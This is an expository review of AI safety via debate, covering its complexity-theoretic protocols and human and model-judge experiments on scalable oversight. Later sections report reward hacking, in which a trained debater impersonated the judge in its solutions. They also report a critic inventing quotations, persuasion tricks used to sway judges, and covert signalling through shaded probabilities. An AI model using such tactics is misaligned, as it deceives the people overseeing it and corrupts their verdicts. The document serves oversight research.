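For instance, when Alice and Bob are asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument instead of every argument about both places, and Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through. The judge also has to wait until one side has nothing to add, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's first answer.

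"AI Safety via Debate" proves its theorem by replacing the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. If only Alice speaks, H can check any claim that has a short proof. If Bob may reply once, the debate can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts x and y", because Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a longer claim of this kind, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate a polynomial number of times, so a debate with that many turns can settle it. This result is usually written DEBATE = PSPACE.

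An example of counting prime numbers shows what the debaters have to know. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19, with 11 below 32 and eight above. Bob says the second count is false. Alice splits that range in two and gives a count for each half, and Bob points to the false one. They repeat this until, after six splits in total, Alice is left claiming that 63 is prime, and H can see that it is 7 × 9.

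For numbers of up to 200 bits, the game takes only 200 rounds. But Bob has to know the true count in the ranges Alice names, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. They present the theorem as an analogy to show that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Why human judgment calls for a second debater

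Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover is enough for any problem in PSPACE, but a second prover is necessary when some steps of the computation are questions that a person must answer.

In the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, the verifier replaces bits with random numbers, such as the 6, 2 and 4 in the sum-check example. Suppose one step is the question "Does this clause protect the buyer?", written as a string of bits. A person can answer this and any other question written that way. But the verifier would also need the answer for a string whose third bit has been replaced by 4, which doesn't correspond to any question. A mathematician could define an answer by interpolating between the person's answers to all the real questions, but with questions 100 bits long, that might take 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

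Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not hold in general once computations can consult a black box, or oracle. If the oracle's answers are random, then with probability 1 some problems in PSPACE cannot be verified with a single prover, so no single-prover protocol can cover PSPACE for every oracle.

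Debate avoids the problem because the debaters choose only ordinary bits. Every question that H passes on to the person is a real one, so the chain of "there is" and "for every" works as before. The theorem relativizes, but it needs a stronger assumption about the provers than Shamir's protocol, which allows its single prover to be arbitrarily dishonest. The debaters must really compete, and the guarantee fails if Bob colludes with Alice or is too weak to answer her.

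Relativizing is only a minimum requirement. When every party has the same oracle, the debaters know exactly what the person would say, so the model includes the limits of human intuition but not any gaps in the AI systems' knowledge of people.

### Cross-examination

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed letting each debater question separate copies of its opponent. The copies cannot see one another's answers, so they contradict each other unless they all describe the same underlying argument. To do this with a language model, the questioner only has to run the model again with the earlier messages removed.

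Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown that a verifier can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. Their proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, and their theorem does not relativize, although the version with competing debaters does relativize.

In the simplest use of cross-examination, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge then has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. If the computation is a circuit with s gates, Bob needs log₂ s bits to name a gate. The judge reads those bits, the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

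No protocol can do much better, because if a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each one based on the earlier ones, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits across all possible readings. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that reading on the order of log n bits is enough to decide everything that efficient debate can decide. Tossing coins doesn't help the judge further in the cases that matter most.

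These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. They also count bits without regard to how hard each one is to judge, so a bit that records whether two numbers match counts the same as one that records whether a contract is fair.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano also described how, when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can build a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

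*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with factoring. Let N be the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false.

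Both debaters know that something is wrong, because a quick test shows that N is not prime. But the test does not reveal a factor. To win, Bob has to pick the range that contains one, then pick again each time Alice divides a range, until only a single number is left. That amounts to factoring N, a problem hard enough that the RSA cryptosystem relies on its difficulty. If Bob guesses, his chance of being right is one in 1,000 after one round and one in a million after two. He will almost certainly dispute a true claim, and the judge will rule for Alice.

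In this example the judge could accept the quick test, but the rules of a recursive debate allow Bob only to choose a subclaim. The judge also cannot rule against Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw. If N were prime, an honest Alice could make the same 1,000 claims, and Bob would find no flaw because all of them would be true.

Unlike a challenger in a blockchain dispute game, Bob has no program to rerun. Participants in early debate experiments encountered obfuscated arguments that nobody had planned, so the problem also occurs outside number theory.

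### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removes the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob can find any false step by checking them all. A person then judges only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

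Alice can also propose the plan herself. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she could design a literature review, justify the design and carry it out, and Bob could dispute any step.

This protocol's drawback is that a complete argument must exist and be short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in software, the programmer would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. The protocol also cannot help with correct answers that an AI system may reach in a reasonable time without having any argument of reasonable length that people could check.

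People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as random, as if each question were put to a person drawn at random from some population.

1. Alice states the probability, p, that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, which is random as long as one of them is honest. If the result is at most p, the debate continues as if the answer had been yes.
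3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute p. The judge then polls people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from p.

How much error the procedure can tolerate depends on K, which measures how sensitive its result is to error. If nobody's chance of saying yes to any question changes by more than ε, the chance that the procedure ends in yes must change by less than Kε. The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contrasts finding the average answer in a population with finding whether an odd number of people said yes. A few wrong answers hardly change the average, so K is small. But a single wrong answer changes whether the number is odd, so K grows with the size of the population.

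### Twenty million judgments

In both the 2023 paper and the conference version, the judge in a dispute draws 192·d²·log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. The logarithm must be natural, because the proof relies on this many samples to keep the chance of a bad estimate below 1/50.

For K = 1, d is 150, and the formula gives 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million samples. If each sample is one person's judgment lasting one minute, one dispute takes about 166 years of full-time work. Doubling K quadruples the number of samples.

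The number is so large because the judge has to measure opinion very precisely. Alice loses if her probability is off by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 when K = 1. If she says that 75% of people would find a flaw in a certain study, the poll has to distinguish 75% from about 75.2%.

Part of the total comes from loose mathematics, as the researchers did not try to minimise the constants. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the same assurance with about 3.3 million samples, a sixth as many. The researchers also used Lean to check a version of the protocol with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which documents the Lean proof, explains that the proof establishes correctness, counts only questions to the oracle as time and does not cover memory.

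Under the theorem, the number of judgments doesn't grow with T, so an argument with a trillion steps needs no more judgments than one with a thousand. People could carry out the whole procedure themselves with at most T judgments and be right with probability above 2/3, while the debate guarantees only 3/5. With these constants and K = 1, a disputed debate saves human effort only if the argument needs more than about 20 million judgments. Disputes may be rare, which would lower the average number of judgments per debate, but raising the success rate from 3/5 to 99% takes a majority vote over about 130 debates.

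The debaters need even more samples than the judge, but their samples are predictions of what people would say. For a procedure of 1,000 steps with K = 1, an honest debater draws about 50 million samples at every step. The theorem assumes that these predictions follow the same probabilities as people's real answers.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can also misuse the judge's tolerance by shading each probability slightly up or down. She can convey something about a different question this way without changing who wins, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having Bob look for a consistent lean in her probabilities over many rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more to check.

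### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursive debate, in which Alice never writes out the full argument. They dealt with obfuscation by asking Bob only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than to find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims.
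3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the two of them repeat the process with that subclaim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

Alice scores points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she did not. At each level before the last, Bob's new probabilities are also compared with the one he gave for the claim above, so he cannot change his estimate undetected.

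Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, the obfuscated argument earns her nothing.

The same answer from Bob can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose she offers 100 subclaims, all true and all needed. Bob says that exactly one is false, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows he is wrong, but his estimate for any subclaim she picks is off by only 0.01, so her reward is barely larger than a liar's.

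The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For the chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. When two thirds of a large body of studies support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is only 4.

An honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she sometimes lies, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that amount is 1/256, so training may require hundreds of debates to get much useful signal.

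If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when her claim is true. The protocol is designed this way because the rules provide no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob's work also grows with 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion when q is 10, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It also requires Bob to be adapted to the Alice he faces, which in training means updating him several times for each update to Alice.

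The main theorem in the original preprint mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

### How many arguments are stable

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that introduced the original version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) argued that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim. They left open how often claims have such support and whether a judge can tell that the pieces of evidence are independent.

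In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Elsewhere in the discussion, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. A judge can avoid being deceived by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty is to accept the honest ones as well. She understood the stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can build up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

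Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. This would help with a scientific paper that contains a theorem. It is less clear what to do about a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can matter and no program can check what the parties meant.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

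### Checking in proportion to sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to debate next. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

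Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her list, the probability that she lied about it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

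For instance, Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of the 66 are lies, and one random check finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4. But if she lists only 50, a single lie can change the result. One random check finds that lie with probability 1/50, and Bob must check all 50 papers to be certain.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this to any rule for combining subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their sum, ρ, as small as possible. For 66 papers out of 99, he gives each listed paper a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For 50 out of 99, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. This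 is the same ρ as in the stability condition.

If the debate goes through d levels, Bob has to find a lie at every level, which happens with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The debaters have to repeat the debate a small multiple of ρᵈ times to be confident of catching a lie. The next table compares the options for a three-level argument in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims, giving 970,299 basic claims. The figures for the new protocol are for a 99% chance of catching a lie.

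| Method | Human judgments | Work for the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every basic claim | 970,299 | none |
| Doubly-efficient debate, if people's answers never vary | 1 | both go through all 970,299 claims |
| New protocol, ρ = 4 | about 290 | about 290 debates with 297 subclaims each |
| New protocol, ρ = 50 | about 576,000 | about 576,000 such debates |

An honest Alice wins every time if she has an argument with low enough sensitivity and can answer each subclaim correctly. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and Bob can follow the same strategy whatever Alice does. He also avoids the factor of 2³ᑫ, which would be enormous for 99 subclaims.

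This limit again excludes some correct arguments. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but an honest Alice who relies on that count loses under a limit of ρ = 4. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments deserves suspicion.

### Why ρᵈ is a limit

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge, working together, must ask the oracle at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. For 90% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, they need at least 52 questions. If they ask fewer, there is always some set of basic claims that would overturn the conclusion but that they are not likely enough to examine.

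This total includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgment. In that protocol, Bob predicts the human judgment on every basic claim, and each prediction counts as a question.

The bound depends on three further assumptions. Bob and the judge must treat human judgment as a black box that they can learn about only by asking questions. The basic questions must all be different, since otherwise one answer could settle many claims at once. Alice's breakdown of the argument must be fixed and fully visible to Bob. Seeing all of it makes his task easier, so the bound also holds for real debates in which he sees less.

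To get past the limit, a protocol would have to drop one of these assumptions or use something the model leaves out. Bob might be able to exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. A protocol could also look inside the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment because it would mean reading the code behind that judgment.

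### When people give the wrong answer

In all these theorems, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. The doubly-efficient protocol allows people to disagree, but it treats the share who say yes as the truth. If 90% of people make the same mistake, polling 20 million of them only estimates that 90% more precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

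Even occasional random mistakes by human judges would make the October 2026 protocol unreliable as written. With ρ = 4 and three levels, catching a liar with 99% probability takes about 290 debates, and a single loss counts as proof that Alice was wrong. If people misjudge 1% of basic claims, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of winning all 290. The judge could instead decide by how often Alice loses, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% of the debates and a liar at least 2.5%. But that takes more debates, and it works only if the mistakes are random and the judge knows roughly how common they are.

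Alice also writes the subclaims, so she can steer a debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. Charlie Steiner raised this in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, giving the example of judges who find any claim with a positive tone more probable. Steiner thought Bob would have no defence, because the biased answers he could predict might contradict one another, and Alice scores points whenever Bob is inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. He regards debate as a shortcut for a much longer procedure in which people judge every branch of the argument. If people are biased, he thought, that procedure may already give the wrong answer. He also thought some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

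## Debate experiments with fallible judges

The theorems about debate assume that people answer the final question correctly. In experiments, people and weaker AI models have instead judged whole debates, and researchers have counted how often they picked the right side. Debate raised the judges' accuracy in some experiments and made no difference in others. Even where it helped, many judges chose the wrong answer.

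### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers, in one or two turns, to judges who lacked full access to the passage. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the passage from judges, who saw only the quotes debaters chose to show them. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. In consultancy, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

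In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as both debaters and judges. According to Quanta Magazine, the judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters were trained to persuade, compared with 54% without any debate. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Julian Michael said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this judge was too easy to exploit because it accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. The new judge still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and no other protocol they tested showed a significant gain.

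The debaters in these experiments had a text that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate may have helped partly by finding the relevant passages, not by improving the judge's reasoning. A person who oversees a more capable AI system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

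The rules for the adviser also affect the comparison. Many experiments made the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues argue that this makes consultancy look worse than it would if the adviser chose its own answer.

### People who already hold an opinion

Michael's judges had no strong views about the stories they judged. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Language models that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

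Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer. About half the judges began with a false general belief of this kind.

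Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no secret text, so their only advantage over the judges was knowing more. Each person judged one debate or consultancy, and the table gives the share of correct answers before and after it. The voting figures combine the answers of people who judged debates.

| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
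| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The margin of error for a group that size is about ten percentage points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group started unusually low, at 41%, and judges who guessed again would have moved towards 50%.

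Confident judges were more accurate. Across the debate and deliberation groups, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, but only 28% of judgments were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

### Rhetoric and persuasion

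A debater can also win over a judge without adding any evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured this using detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both debaters had the full story, while the judges learned about the case only from the debate.

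The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, adding professional jargon, using logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on information introduced early. They applied each method sometimes to the true accusation and sometimes to the false one. In all, 369 people each judged one of 68 debates and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four methods had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Too few people saw each method to establish its effect separately.

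These figures show that the tricks can sway people, but not how often debaters would try them. Liu and colleagues told the models to use the tricks, and kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's replies unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick.

Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it better. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether instructions to focus on such evidence would help.

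Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

AI systems are already more persuasive than most people in one-to-one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how far conversations shifted participants' agreement with British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary people shifted it by 4.7 points, and AI shifted it by 8.2 points more than they did. The best amateurs from a four-round tournament shifted it by 7.2 points, 5.6 fewer than AI. These conversations had no opposing side, and the study measured changes of opinion, not accuracy. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent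 might cancel much of the effect, but Liu's results suggest that this may not happen when only one side exploits a bias.

Holland and colleagues point out that a debate can cause problems even when the judge reaches the right verdict, because it can influence what the judge believes about other matters.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Many developers already use language models as judges because human judgments are slow and expensive. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, in which the stronger model proposed a solution and the weaker one judged it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the problem and the solution. Debate added a critic that agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, while consultancy used only the proposer.

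The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identified correct and incorrect solutions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
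| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

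In *When does debate help a weak judge*, most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this was a "scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial.

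Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the same debates that seemed to help people. In one set of tests, where the models were given no prior belief, the debates raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results. In the paper's debate game, the overseer did better as its general ability increased, while the model trying to deceive it gained nothing from being more capable. The setup assumed that both debaters would really argue against each other. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate also had the highest success rate of the paper's four oversight games, but success in all four declined as the overseen system became stronger.

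### Training debaters to win

Debate is meant to train AI systems, so it matters which behaviour the judge's verdicts reward. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose scoring every protocol by how much it favours truth-telling over deception. They argue that earlier debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed training experiment so far. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers knew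 the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution. The judge voted on it eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution and received the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by the time training was 30% complete, these comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

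With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, Alice's accuracy stayed near its best level instead of collapsing. This matters because on tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training to avoid a collapse.

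This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. But a short critique may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

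The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. With the normal judge, her reply made no difference, which is consistent with Elasky's result.

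Bob's original instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because attacking them brought more reward. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He learned to do this only slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. An honest debater may therefore know the answer and still fail to convince a weak judge.

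Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, which led the experimenters to limit its reasoning artificially. Both experiments used mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong. When a question has no such answer, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

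### Independent and shared errors

Repeating Freivalds' matrix check reduces the chance of error because each trial uses fresh coin tosses. Adding judges helps in the same way only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of 11 judges is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

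Most groups would fall between these extremes. Suppose all the judges are wrong on the same one question in ten, and they err independently on the rest, at a rate that makes each judge wrong 30% of the time overall. A majority vote of 11 judges is then wrong about 12% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 10%.

A larger group can even do worse than a smaller one if a question misleads most people. Suppose each judge has a 55% chance of choosing the true side. A majority of 101 independent judges would then be right about 84% of the time. If the false side uses a trick that lowers each judge's chance by 8.6 percentage points, the average effect in Liu's study, the majority would be right only about 23% of the time. The judges are still independent, but the trick pushes them all toward the false side.

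The evidence suggests that language models share many of their errors. In Kenton's baseline, taking eight votes did not protect the judge, because one model cast them all and Alice could learn its weaknesses. Different models can also have the same weakness. In 60 to 65% of their errors, the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives more direct evidence. On 83 questions that a specialised judging model had answered confidently but wrongly, the median verdict of three language models agreed with the wrong answer 82 times. Taking the median of several judges never significantly beat the best single judge. The 83 questions covered only confident errors, which are probably harder for other judges to avoid, and some of the reference answers may be wrong.

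Panels of judges may benefit more from discussion when they mix different models. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, discuss a debate, and the panels' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels made up of copies of one model did not improve. In groups of three copies that had to agree, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Discussion can therefore turn separate errors into a shared one. But the researchers deliberately gave these judges opposing beliefs, so the figures do not show how often models share errors naturally.

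Research on people also gives reason to expect shared errors. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews controlled experiments that found anchoring, framing effects and confirmation bias in both jurors and professional judges. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking an AI system's answers, participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

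Carro's voting results don't settle how independent people's errors are. Three independent judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would reach a correct majority about 67% of the time. The study's small groups reached 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. With about 72 groups, chance could explain the difference. None of these studies has measured what proportion of human errors in debates most judges share, which determines how much a larger panel can help.

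### A verifier with two error rates

A person can reach a wrong verdict because the check missed the flaw or because they did the check incorrectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model these failures separately. Let q be the largest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person does it correctly, and let c be the smallest probability that the person does it correctly. The overall probability of passing a false claim is then at most 1 − c(1 − q), since in the worst case every incorrectly done check passes the claim.

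Freivalds' check has q = 1/2. If the person carries it out correctly 90% of the time, the combined rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Requiring eight passes in a row then brings the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, since 0.55⁸ is about 0.008. But Zhang and colleagues' rule rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check makes it more likely that the person will reject a true claim by mistake. The table shows this tradeoff if the AI system always answers adequately.

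| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed for at most 1% false acceptance | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 100% |
| 99% | 7 | 93% |
| 90% | 8 | 43% |
| 70% | 11 | 2% |

Splitting a long review into small, easy checks can raise c, but it may make each check less likely to find the flaw. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking one requirement at random. If the schedule violates one of 100 requirements, a single check has a 1% chance of finding the violation. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of false acceptance to 5%, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. PCPs avoid this problem by rewriting a proof so that one error affects many places.

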